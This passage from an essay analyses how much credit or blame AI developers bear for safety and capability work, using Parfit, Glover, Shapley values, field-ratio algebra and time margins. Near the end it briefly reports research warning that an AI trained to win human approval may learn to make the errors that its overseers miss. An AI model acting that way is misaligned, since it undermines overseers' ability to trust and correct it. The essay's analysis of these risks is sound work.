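In his first example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four other people are ready to do it. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people on your own. The Share-of-the-Total View implies that you should join, because your equal share of the hundred lives would be twenty, more than the ten you could save alone. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so your joining saves no additional miners and the ten people die.

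Parfit repairs the view by subtracting from your share whatever your joining takes from the others' shares. Your joining reduces the credit of each of the other four from 25 lives to 20. Together they lose 20, which cancels your own 20 and leaves you with no credit.

Equal shares can also err in the other direction. Suppose only four people are available for a second rescue, all four are needed to save the hundred, and you could instead save fifty other people on your own. Your share of the hundred would be 25, so by that measure you should save the fifty, even though fifty fewer people would be saved overall. To get the right answer, we have to also credit you with the 75 lives that you enable the other three to save. Your total is then a hundred, and so is each of theirs. Parfit saw no problem in this, because each of them does save a hundred lives with the others' help. But adding the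 four totals together would give 400 lives when only 100 were saved.

Comparing what happens with and without you gives the right answer in both rescues, but it has more trouble when two men shoot Parfit at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither man's act makes any difference, so on Parfit's account neither harms him. To avoid concluding that neither does wrong, Parfit added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The set must be that of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this condition, it would include an uninvolved person such as Fred Astaire, since Parfit would also have lived if both gunmen and Astaire had all acted differently. On this account, two leading AI laboratories could share responsibility for an early capability, while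 a small laboratory that had no chance of building it would not.

By 1988 Parfit thought this had been his own mistake, and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. He looked instead for an earlier individual act that did make a difference. Suppose the gunmen agreed beforehand to shoot, and at that point neither would have gone ahead without the other. By agreeing, each made the other's shot more likely. If they made no agreement, a gunman who would lose nothing by holding back should do so as long as there was the slightest chance that the other would hold back too.

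Something similar may be true of competing developers. If a laboratory's announcement prompted a rival to start building a model, the laboratory can't defend its own work by saying the rival would have built the same model. The announcement's effect on the rival belongs in R. The defense works only if the rival would have gone ahead regardless, which is hard for a company to know after years of racing its competitors.

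Parfit also came to think that we may use shares only where the average effect equals the marginal effect (the effect of one more act). He denied that there is a fixed quantity of blame to divide, so two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that a single murderer would.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Another philosopher, Jonathan Glover, had examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer could say the same. He still takes the excuse seriously, because he holds that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarizes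 his position as the view that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, so the excuse depends on whether that is true of the act in question.

Glover answers with an example in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes the meal of one of its hundred villagers. A week later the bandits have moral doubts about doing this again, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and no villager could notice the loss of one. Each bandit therefore believes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are exactly as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, we should count each contribution as a fraction of the harm, however small, rather than as zero. He calls this the *principle of divisibility*.

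The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election. If a candidate wins by a thousand votes, removing any one of those votes wouldn't change the result. Whether the principle applies to AI developers therefore depends on how the field advances. If every improvement to models brings dangerous capabilities a few hours closer, developers are like the bandits, and none can treat its own contribution as zero. If progress depends on one discovery that several laboratories are each about to make, the work of any one of them is more like a surplus vote.

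Glover thinks the excuse that somebody else would do the job overlooks side effects, even when it is true. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, whereas the other candidates probably weren't choosing work for its social value. Accepting the job may make such work more respectable among colleagues. Refusing it on principle may discredit the work slightly, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. In some cases the side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a *spiral*. For example, when people abandon a currency, confidence in it falls and more people abandon it. It is hard to predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will go, as it is with a race between AI companies.

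Glover doesn't claim that side effects always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might be right to accept the job. Some people would refuse it even then, on a principle that Glover takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. This principle resembles the firm-level reading, on which a developer is responsible only for what it does itself. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that we can keep our hands clean. He adds that we often admire a person for acting on a principle we wouldn't recommend, because judging people is different from judging acts.

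### Dividing the result with the Shapley value

Suppose two laboratories are both working on a dangerous capability, and either one alone would bring it forward by two years. If one of them stopped, the capability would still arrive two years early. Each laboratory can therefore truthfully say that it made no difference, even though together they caused the capability to arrive two years early.

Safety work can lead to the opposite error. Suppose one company invents a method for catching dangerous behaviour in models and another adopts it in a product that millions of people use. The result is a safety gain of two units, and there would be no gain if either company had not acted. Each can therefore claim the full two units, so their claims add up to four.

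Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines *counterfactual impact* as the value of the world with an agent minus its value without the agent, and argues that this measure misleads when several agents are involved. Sempere prefers the *Shapley value*, named after Lloyd Shapley. To calculate it, we list every order in which the contributors could have joined. In each order, we note how much the total rises when a given contributor joins those already there. The contributor's Shapley value is the average of these increases over all the orders:

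φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

Here n is the number of contributors, v is the total that a group achieves, and B is the group that joined before contributor i. The sum runs over all n! orders.

Laboratories A and B can join in either order. Whichever joins first adds two years and the other adds nothing, so each adds an average of one year. In the safety case, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds two units, so each adds an average of one unit.

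| Case | Actual total | What each claims by comparing with and without | Sum of the claims | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either laboratory is enough | 2 years | 0 years | 0 years | 1 year |
| Inventor and adopter are both needed | 2 units | 2 units | 4 units | 1 unit |

So a simple with-and-without comparison can fail to count replaceable capability work against a developer and can count joint safety work twice. Both errors make an AI company that does both kinds of work look better than it should. Shapley values avoid these errors because they always add up to the actual total. They also give the same credit to contributors who add the same amount, which EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists as an advantage.

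The double counting grows when more companies adopt a method. Suppose three companies adopt the inventor's method and gain two units each, six in all. The inventor can claim all six and each adopter can claim two, which makes twelve. The Shapley values are three for the inventor and one for each adopter. This matters for any developer that takes credit for safety spillover, since the companies that adopted its methods will want credit for the same gains.

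As a measure of blame, the Shapley value has the odd feature that a laboratory's share shrinks when more laboratories could have done the same thing. If ten laboratories could each have brought the capability forward on their own, each one's share falls from a year to a fifth of a year. An eleventh laboratory that joined without changing the outcome would slightly reduce the blame assigned to each of the others. Parfit's remark about the two murderers applies here too.

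### What a decision-maker should ask

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on how people who want to do good should work together, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations involving cooperation. It may be a defensible way to share out credit afterwards, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what to do. In Parfit's first rescue, the Shapley value of each of the five people on the platform is twenty lives, so someone who chose the option with the larger value would join the rescue and leave ten other people to die. In the second, it is 25 lives, so the same person would leave to save fifty people and let a hundred die. In both cases the Shapley value equals the equal share that Parfit rejected.

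In both worked cases, the Shapley value alone doesn't show how much would change if a developer stopped. Each laboratory has a value of one year, and the inventor and adopter have one unit each. But nothing changes if one laboratory stops, while the whole safety gain disappears if the inventor does. Anyone deciding whether to stop needs to know which situation they are in.

A decision-maker should therefore still ask what its own choice changes, without treating a likely replacement as a certain one. Suppose that laboratory A is sure to succeed, B has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the capability would arrive two years later if neither succeeded. A's work then brings the capability forward by an expected 0.2 years, so A can no longer claim that it makes no difference. Parfit makes the same point about voting, arguing that a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a presidential election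 is worth taking seriously when the result affects two hundred million people.

If B is certain to succeed, A's managers may correctly conclude that stopping alone would achieve nothing. B's managers can reach the same conclusion about A, so both continue and the capability arrives two years early. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that someone who has made the best choice available, given what others do, should also ask whether a group they belong to could do better and whether they could persuade it to. A could offer to stop if B does. Parfit thought such conditional promises, which take effect only if everybody makes them, could work among people who know one another to be trustworthy, but that large groups would rarely reach unanimity. Two laboratories in one country therefore have a better chance of agreeing than ten in several countries. A government with authority over both laboratories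 can compare what happens with and without a rule that binds them both, and that difference is the full two years.

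## When a developer that mostly builds capabilities raises the field's ratio

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends that society aim for a high ratio of progress on AI safeguards to progress on potentially dangerous capabilities. A rough stand-in for this is the *field ratio*, total safety work divided by total capability work across all developers. A company that puts nine-tenths of its effort into capabilities can still raise the field ratio if the other developers put in an even larger share.

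The numbers in this section are illustrations, not estimates of the real field. A unit of work can be one researcher working for one year.

### The condition

Let S and C now stand for the safety work and capability work that the field would do without the developer. ΔS and ΔC are the amounts by which the developer changes those two totals, once we have allowed for displacement, rivals' reaction and safety spillover. The developer raises the field ratio if

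(S + ΔS) / (C + ΔC) > S / C

Both denominators are positive, so we can multiply both sides by C × (C + ΔC) without reversing the inequality:

C × S + C × ΔS > S × C + S × ΔC

The product of S and C appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves C × ΔS > S × ΔC. If the developer adds to the field's capability work, ΔC is positive, and we can divide both sides by C × ΔC:

ΔS / ΔC > S / C

The developer therefore raises the field's ratio exactly when the ratio of safety to capabilities it adds is higher than the field's ratio would be without it. It doesn't have to add more safety than capabilities.

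Suppose the rest of the field does 200 units of safety work and 9,800 units of capability work, a ratio of 2.04%. A new lab adds 100 units of safety work and 900 of capability work. Its own ratio is 11.1%, and the field's ratio rises to 300 / 10,700, or 2.80%. To raise the field's ratio, the lab needed only a little more than one unit of safety work for every 49 units of capability work. Just 19 units of safety work would have been enough, though about 98% of the lab's work would then have been on capabilities.

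The bar is so low because the rest of the field neglects safety. If the other developers put 2,500 of their 10,000 units into safety and 7,500 into capabilities, the field ratio would be 33.3%, and the same lab would lower it to 31.0%. The lab's staff and work are identical in both cases, so whether it improves the field's balance depends as much on its competitors as on the lab itself.

The size of the change follows from the same algebra:

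change in field ratio = ΔC / (C + ΔC) × (ΔS / ΔC − S / C)

Here the lab does 8.4% of the field's capability work, and its ratio is about 9.1 percentage points above everyone else's, so it raises the field ratio by 0.76 points. A very high ratio doesn't help much if the developer is tiny. A group that did one unit of safety work and nothing else would raise the field ratio to only 2.05%, and a group that did ten units of safety work and one of capability work would raise it to 2.14%.

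Comparing percentages is easier when a decision reduces capability work, because ΔC is then negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The ratio rises whenever safety grows by a larger percentage than capabilities, or shrinks by a smaller one. The company in the earlier example slightly improved the field's ratio by building more slowly because the field lost 2 of its 30 safety researchers (6.7%) but 45 of its 470 capability researchers (9.6%).

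### Comparing the developer with the right field

Economists face the same problem when they measure how much new firms contribute to an industry's productivity. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) shows that entrants raise the industry's average productivity if and only if they are more productive than the surviving firms in the same period. The entrants' contribution equals their market share times the difference between their productivity and that of the surviving firms. The formula for the field ratio has the same form, with the lab's share of capability work in place of market share.

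Two older methods compare the entrants' productivity with the industry's in the earlier period, or with an average of the earlier and later periods. When productivity is growing, both benchmarks are too low, so the methods overstate the entrants' contribution. Melitz and Polanec found that in Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity rose by 40–50% between 1995 and 2000, the errors for entry and exit were as large as 10 percentage points of that growth.

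An AI lab makes this mistake if it compares itself with the field as it was when the lab opened. Suppose that some years later the other developers do 1,500 units of safety work and 10,000 of capability work, a ratio of 15%. The lab, still adding 100 units of safety work and 900 of capability work, now lowers the field's ratio to 14.7%, although its own ratio is far above the field's original 2.04%. But if the others do 200 of their 1,500 safety units only because they copied the lab, the field's ratio would be 13.0% without the lab, so the lab still raises it. Melitz and Polanec's method can't measure this influence because it removes the entrants from the average and leaves the other firms unchanged.

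### A higher ratio and a wider gap

When the lab raised the field ratio from 2.04% to 2.80%, the field's capability work also grew by 9%, and the gap between capability work and safety work (C − S) widened from 9,600 units to 10,400. A developer narrows the gap only if it adds more safety than capabilities, which requires 49 times as much safety work per unit of capability work as raising the ratio does.

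The difference grows as more labs open. Suppose ten identical labs join the original field, each adding 100 units of safety and 900 of capabilities. Each one raises the field ratio when it joins, and together they triple it to 6.4%, as a supporter can truthfully say. But the field now does 18,800 units of capability work, and the gap between capability and safety work has grown to 17,600. A critic is also right that the labs have almost doubled the work that makes AI more dangerous.

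To decide between them, we need to know how much safety work, X, offsets one unit of capability work. A developer helps when ΔS is greater than X × ΔC. Judging by the field ratio in effect sets X at S / C, or about 0.02, while judging by the gap sets it at 1. The lab that adds 100 units of safety work and 900 of capability work helps if X is below one-ninth and does harm if X is above it.

There is no particular reason to think that X equals the field's present ratio, which only reflects how developers happen to divide their effort. If the average developer is doing a lot of harm, a new one with a somewhat better ratio may do less harm per unit of work while still making the world more dangerous than it would be without that developer.

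### A bar based on the work that remains

In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), Gooen and Shovelain proposed a stricter standard, based on the remaining research. (FAI is "friendly" AI, which has values humans would favour, and AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.) In their model, if people finish the research needed to build AGI before the research needed to make it friendly, the result is an unfriendly AI.

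In one example, friendly AI requires 2,000 more units of safety research and AGI requires only 20 more units of AGI research, so each unit of AGI research has to come with 100 units of safety research. A project that produces 20 units of safety research and one of AGI research makes the problem worse, although it is overwhelmingly a safety project. It leaves 1,980 units of safety research and 19 of AGI research to be done, so later projects need a ratio of about 104 to 1.

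A developer can raise the field's ratio and still fail this test. Suppose the field in our example still needs 1,000 units of safety work and 5,000 units of capability work before dangerous AI is possible, a ratio of 20%. The lab does 100 units of safety work and 900 of capability work, which leaves 900 and 4,100. The remaining work must now have a ratio of 22%. Although the lab has raised the ratio of the work done, the other developers have to be more safety-focused than before if safety is to be ready in time.

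Gooen and Shovelain calculate how much research a safety project would need to produce if the rest of the world did hardly any safety research. If friendly AI takes ten times as much research as AGI, a project that leaks no AGI research has to produce ten times as much safety research as the world's total AGI research. If it leaks 0.05 units of AGI research for each unit of safety research, it has to produce twenty times as much. At a leak of 0.1, it can never produce enough, because each unit of safety research creates the need for another.

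They did not try to estimate the real quantities, and X is much easier to define in their model than in reality. If developers had a long time to make an AGI safe after building it, less safety research would be needed beforehand, and the ratio would be smaller.

The bar also affects which projects people choose. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, an essay on safety research inside AI companies, predicts that people who join a company to work on alignment will by default look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a project just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. Almost any project would meet a bar of one safety unit for every 49 capability units.

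### What others would have done

So far, all of the lab's work has been additional, meaning that no one else would have done it. Now suppose that others would have done 90% of its capability work anyway. The lab then adds 90 units of capabilities to the field and 100 of safety, and the field ratio rises to 3.03%. The lab can now say that it adds more safety than capabilities, even though it has nine capability researchers for every safety researcher. The gap between capabilities and safety also narrows slightly, from 9,600 to 9,590.

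That statement depends heavily on the 90% figure. If others would have done only 88% of the capability work, the lab adds 108 units of capabilities and the statement is false. The claim that the lab raises the ratio is much safer, since it would hold even if others would have done none of that work.

The usual argument for a high figure is that AI research moves fast. The project proposal *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* presents the argument that if you don't do a piece of capability research, someone else probably will, likely within six months. It mostly accepts this argument but still recommends that researchers think about their effects on capabilities. Even if the six-month figure is right, someone who compares events with and without the work will count it as additional after three months but as displaced after a year.

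Headcounts can also make replacement look more certain than it is. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* considers a safety researcher who might advance capabilities by accident while working on *robustness* (making AI cope with unusual inputs). With roughly 300,000 people working on AI and 300 on alignment, one person's side effects seem negligible. But the essay counts only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022, and few of them had much to do with superintelligent AI. It guesses that the researcher is one of about ten people doing comparable work. The argument is sound even if that guess is wrong, because replacement depends on how many people would have done this particular work, and for frontier models that may be very few.

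Others might also have done the lab's safety work. Guest and colleagues warn funders that paying for alignment research that mainly makes models more useful may replace money companies would have spent anyway. Companies have less incentive to reduce large-scale risks, because much of the harm would fall on other people, progress is hard to measure, and a company that pays for the work may lose ground to competitors that don't. Guest and colleagues give examples of work focused on these risks, such as deliberately building models with dangerous flaws to study them.

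Outside safety research can even be harmful if it replaces work a company would otherwise have done itself. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that the company then has more resources left for capabilities. In that case, the outside research raises C without adding to S.

Now suppose that others would have done 80 of the lab's 100 safety units, that none of its 900 capability units would have been done otherwise, and that rivals add another 300 units of capabilities because they feel more pressure. The lab then adds 20 units of safety and 1,200 of capabilities to the field, and the ratio falls to 2.00%.

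| Illustrative case | Safety added | Capabilities added | Field ratio | Gap (C − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field without the lab | 0 | 0 | 2.04% | 9,600 |
| All the lab's work is additional | 100 | 900 | 2.80% | 10,400 |
| Others would have done 90% of its capability work | 100 | 90 | 3.03% | 9,590 |
| Others would have done 80% of its safety work, and rivals react | 20 | 1,200 | 2.00% | 10,780 |
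| Others would have done 80% of its safety work and 90% of its capability work, and rivals react | 20 | 390 | 2.16% | 9,970 |

If most of the additional safety work is lost, rivals can add much less capability work before the field's ratio falls. At one safety unit for every 49 capability units, 100 additional safety units offset 4,900 capability units. The lab adds 900 of those itself, so rivals could add up to 4,000 in response. With only 20 additional safety units, the limit is 980, and rivals can add no more than 80.

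In the last row, the verdict depends heavily on how much of the lab's capability work others would have done anyway. With 20 additional safety units and a reaction of 300, the lab passes if that share is more than about 24%. Two people who agree about everything else will therefore reach opposite verdicts if one estimates the share at 15% and the other at 35%, and both estimates would be hard to rule out.

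### Which capability work to count

Whether the lab raises the field's ratio also depends on which work counts toward C, since much machine-learning research, as Ngo pointed out, only improves some narrow application. Suppose that only a tenth of the other developers' capability work, or 980 units, brings dangerous systems closer, while all 900 of the lab's units do. The field's ratio without the lab is then 200 / 980, or 20.4%, and the lab lowers it to 16.0%, even if all its safety work is additional.

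Anyone who narrows the count of capability work should narrow the count of safety work in the same way. If all of the lab's safety units address dangerous systems but only 100 of the other developers' 200 do, the ratio starts at 10.2% and the lab raises it to 10.6%. The whole AI industry is therefore a much easier comparison for a frontier developer than other frontier developers are.

### How every lab can improve while the field gets worse

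Conversely, a developer can improve its own record while making the field's balance worse. The simplest example is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend holds within each of several groups but reverses when we combine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* discusses examples from biology to public policy.

Suppose the field consists of two labs. Between one year and the next, both increase the share of their work that goes to safety:

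| Illustrative lab | Safety work, first year | Safety work, second year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 units (20%) | 25 of 100 units (25%) |
| B | 10 of 500 units (2%) | 60 of 2,000 units (3%) |
| Both together | 30 of 600 units (5%) | 85 of 2,100 units (4.0%) |

The field's safety share falls because B, which has the lower share, has grown much faster. Melitz and Polanec describe how to split a change in an industry's average into changes within firms and changes in their relative size. If both labs had stayed the same size, their improvements would have raised the field's safety share from 5% to 6.7%. But A's part of the field shrank from a sixth to less than a twentieth, which lowered the share to 4.0%. The field ratio, which leaves safety work out of the denominator, also falls, from 5.3% to 4.2%.

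On the firm-level reading, B advanced safety faster than capabilities, because its safety work grew sixfold while its capability work quadrupled. But its expansion made the field's ratio lower than it would otherwise have been. If B had stayed as it was while A improved, the field would have done 35 units of safety and 565 of capabilities, a ratio of 6.2%. B's expansion added 50 units of safety and 1,450 of capabilities, a ratio of only 3.4%.

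This assumes that no other lab would have done any of B's new capability work. If other labs would have done more than about 44% of it, B's expansion would have raised the field's ratio. B could argue that they would have, but its own improved record is no evidence of what other labs would have done.

### Units and zero points

These calculations assume that we can add up work across labs. This is reasonable for staff time or money, though an hour of excellent research counts the same as an hour of poor research. It works less well for results, because the total counts a discovery twice if two labs make it.

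Results also need a suitable scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the problem to measuring temperature. Celsius degrees are equal steps, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin. The essay argues that measures of AI capability lack even equal steps. One popular measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. If capability rose in direct proportion to this measure, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

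An arbitrary zero point can determine whether a developer appears to raise or lower the field's ratio. Suppose the units measure safety results instead of work, and we move the zero point so that the field starts with 1,200 units of safety instead of 200. The actual results are the same, and the lab still adds 100 units of safety and 900 of capabilities. But the field's ratio now falls from 12.24% to 12.15% instead of rising.

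Rescaling all safety work by the same factor never changes whether the lab raises or lowers the field's ratio, because the factor multiplies both sides of the condition. For example, if each unit of safety counts as ten, the original field has 2,000 units of safety and the lab adds 1,000. The ratio rises from 20.4% to 28.0%, so the lab still passes.

Whether the gap widens or narrows, however, depends on how safety and capabilities are converted to a common unit. In the original units, the lab widens the gap from 9,600 to 10,400, but if each safety unit counts as ten, the lab narrows it from 7,800 to 7,700. Whether a developer adds more safety than capabilities also depends on this conversion. In researcher-years, the lab adds nine times as much capability work as safety work, but if a year of safety research does as much good as ten years of capability research do harm, the lab adds slightly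 more safety than capabilities.

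## Why a better ratio can still leave safety too late

Whatever units we use, a ratio of safety work to capability work doesn't show when either will be ready. Bostrom's principle was about timing, because he wanted people to have defences before they had the weapons. The *time margin* is the time from when safety work is ready to when the dangerous capability arrives. If the safety work is ready in 2030 and the capability arrives in 2031, the margin is one year. If the capability arrives in 2029 instead, the margin is minus one year, and people live with the danger for a year without adequate protection.

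### When the ratio is enough

Under some conditions, the ratio does determine which comes first. Suppose that safety requires a fixed amount of work, W_S, and the dangerous capability requires another fixed amount, W_C. Both efforts begin on the same day, and all the work is fully divisible, so twice as many researchers finish in half the time. If the field does s units of safety work and c units of capability work a year, safety takes W_S / s years and the capability takes W_C / c. Safety comes first if

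s / c > W_S / W_C

Only the ratio of the speed of safety progress to that of capabilities progress matters here, and a developer that raises it enough will put safety ahead. Gooen and Shovelain's threshold, which is based on the remaining work, is the same condition.

The ratio doesn't determine how much time passes between safety being ready and the capability arriving. Suppose safety needs 600 units of work, the capability needs 700, and the field does 100 units of each a year. Safety is ready after six years and the capability arrives after seven. If developers double both speeds, the times fall to three years and three and a half. Safety is still ready first, but the gap has shrunk from a year to six months. That could be too short if legislators need a year to pass a law or if other companies are slow to install a new safeguard. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI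 R&D Automation*, point out that institutions may not speed up when AI research does.

A faster field also has less time to correct a bad ratio. Wei Dai gave an example in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), where FAI means friendly AI. Suppose unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and the world does 10 a year, while friendly AI needs 2,000 units and the world does one a year. Unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years, or in about 35 if both kinds of work grow by 5% a year. In both cases, only 100 of the 2,000 units for friendly AI are done by then, but the faster world has 65 fewer years in which something might change the outcome. Yudkowsky added that the movement most likely to change it was growing faster than the economy, which made those years more valuable.

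### Research that has to happen in sequence

The condition most likely to fail is that all the work can be split up and done in parallel. In some research each step depends on the one before, so extra people can't do the later steps right away. Yudkowsky suspected that safety has more research of this kind. He expected friendly AI to depend on mathematical insights that build on one another, whereas people could assemble an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces and use computing power to make up for gaps in understanding. If he was right, a general speed-up favours unfriendly AI, even if it adds money and talent to both.

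In 2022, Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky calling for a global ban on advanced AI, illustrated the argument with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 divide into four 25-year pieces. Researchers can work on all four at once, but each takes at least 25 years, no matter how many people work on it.

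Suppose AGI is 26 years away. Researchers who start today on the long pieces, which take 25 years, will finish with a year to spare. Now suppose a project brings AGI forward by two years but also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible research. That is nine-tenths of the safety work, so the project looks excellent to anyone comparing amounts. But AGI now arrives after 24 years, a year before the long pieces are finished, which in Soares's model is fatal. Soares was answering researchers who defend their work by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thought most of them were using up scarce calendar time on divisible work, which wasn't the bottleneck.

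Suppose a dangerous capability is seven years away and the safety work for it needs six. A new lab speeds up the field's capability work by 40% and its safety work by 50%, so the ratio of safety speed to capability speed rises by about 7%. If all the work is divisible, the capability arrives after 7 / 1.4 = 5 years and safety is ready after 6 / 1.5 = 4. But if part of the safety work is a sequence of steps that takes six years regardless of how much work is added, safety is ready a year after the capability arrives.

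| Illustrative case | Capability arrives | Safety is ready | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lab | Year 7 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| With the lab, all work divisible | Year 5 | Year 4 | 1 year |
| With the lab, six-year sequence in the safety work | Year 5 | Year 6 | −1 year |
| The same, with a 6.5-year sequence in the capability work | Year 6.5 | Year 6 | 0.5 years |
| Six-year sequence in the safety work only, with each step 25% faster | Year 5 | Year 4.8 | 0.2 years |

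If the sequence takes six years and nobody can shorten it, the lab could speed up capabilities by at most a sixth before safety came too late. Adding safety staff would not raise that limit.

### Capability research has sequences too

Soares's model assumes a date for AGI, but building AGI may also require steps that nobody can do in parallel. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) examines this possibility in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for the research group Epoch AI. If we double all the workers, machines and land that make a product, we can make at least twice as much by doing the same thing twice. But a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, so more researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

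AI research has two bottlenecks of this sort. Experiments take time, since some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single run shorter. Researchers also have to coordinate, and a million AI researchers are of little use if they all pursue the same idea. Trammell calls whatever lets more of them work usefully at once "parallelization technology". If it improves as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, it doesn't hold back an explosion of progress. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is likely, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem to see when extra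 agents stop helping.

Trammell doesn't compare safety research with capability research, but the time margin depends on that comparison. In the fourth row of the table, the capability work includes six and a half years of steps that must be done in order, so the lab can't bring the capability forward to year five, and safety is ready in time. A limit on splitting research into parallel work is therefore bad for safety only if it holds back safety research more than capability research.

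### How long the safety sequence is

There is only thin evidence that AI safety research is harder to do in parallel than other AI research. In a 2020 forum question, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, someone who found the idea intuitive asked for an article describing it. The replies cited Yudkowsky's essay and an interview in which Paul Christiano appears to reject the claim.

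Christiano had already objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He listed five assumptions the argument needed, including that the main difficulty in safety is the length of the sequence, and put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that people can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. One of Christiano's five assumptions, that a small boost to the whole economy would noticeably affect AI research, matters much less when the question is about a company that builds frontier AI.

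Soares thought that some of the alignment work being done at the time could be only partly split among people working in parallel. Many people can observe the behaviour of models at the same time. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is slower, and a field may have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-working theory and can see past it. He compared this to general relativity and modern algebraic geometry. If making AI safe turns out to be more like engineering, with thousands of tests that separate teams can run, the series of steps that must be done in order could be much shorter.

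In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Toby Ord gave long sequences of work as a reason to start research on a risk early, but he was less sure of this reason than of his others. The examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most. He also warned that people understand distant problems poorly and may work on the wrong one. He thought research on a specific risk could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades too soon. If Ord's couple of years is closer to the truth than Soares's 25, long sequences were a weak reason to start in 2014, when the experts he cited put human-level AI around 2040. They are a stronger reason when dangerous capabilities may be only a few years away.

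### Whether AI can shorten the sequence

Katja Grace's reply to Yudkowsky, *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), suggests one way a faster world could help. More productive researchers get more done in a career, so one person can complete a sequence of work that would otherwise have taken several people, each starting from ignorance. AI tools could have the same effect. If researchers using them complete each step of the six-year sequence 25% faster, safety is ready after 4.8 years, just before the capability arrives. The lab would still have cut the margin from a year to about ten weeks, and even that depends on the tools speeding up the steps in the sequence.

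Anthropic has tested AI agents on the safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as supervisor, which stands in for humans supervising AI smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored methods on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues say that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

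That would be true of work that divides easily among agents. But when the agents chose their own topics, they soon converged on the same few ideas, and they made faster progress after the researchers gave each one a different direction. Even in this small experiment, a training run took up to two hours, so ten runs, each designed in light of the one before, could take most of a day however many agents took part. One of the agents' best ideas also made no clear difference when Wen and colleagues tried it on a full-sized commercial model.

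The problem also came with an automatic score, as did the ten known failures that agents worked on in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). That paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The search for better concepts, which Soares thought would take longest, is this kind of research.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why this could favour capabilities. Capability researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Safety researchers can't release a potentially catastrophic model to see whether it misbehaves, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply. People make systematic errors in such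 judgements, and an AI trained to win their approval may learn to make the errors they miss.

Such errors could also lead a company to believe that its safety work is ready when it isn't. Its time margin would look positive when it was actually negative, and the company might find out only after deploying the model. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps to check the next. Researchers can't finish sooner by checking every generation at once, because the later ones don't exist yet.

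Companies could find out whether AI is helping safety research as much as capability research. Chan and colleagues found little data on this, and recommend testing AI systems on both kinds of research and asking staff how much AI speeds up their work. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, expects automated safety research to help a great deal. But he argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the time available still matters even if AIs do all the alignment work.

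### When extra time is useful

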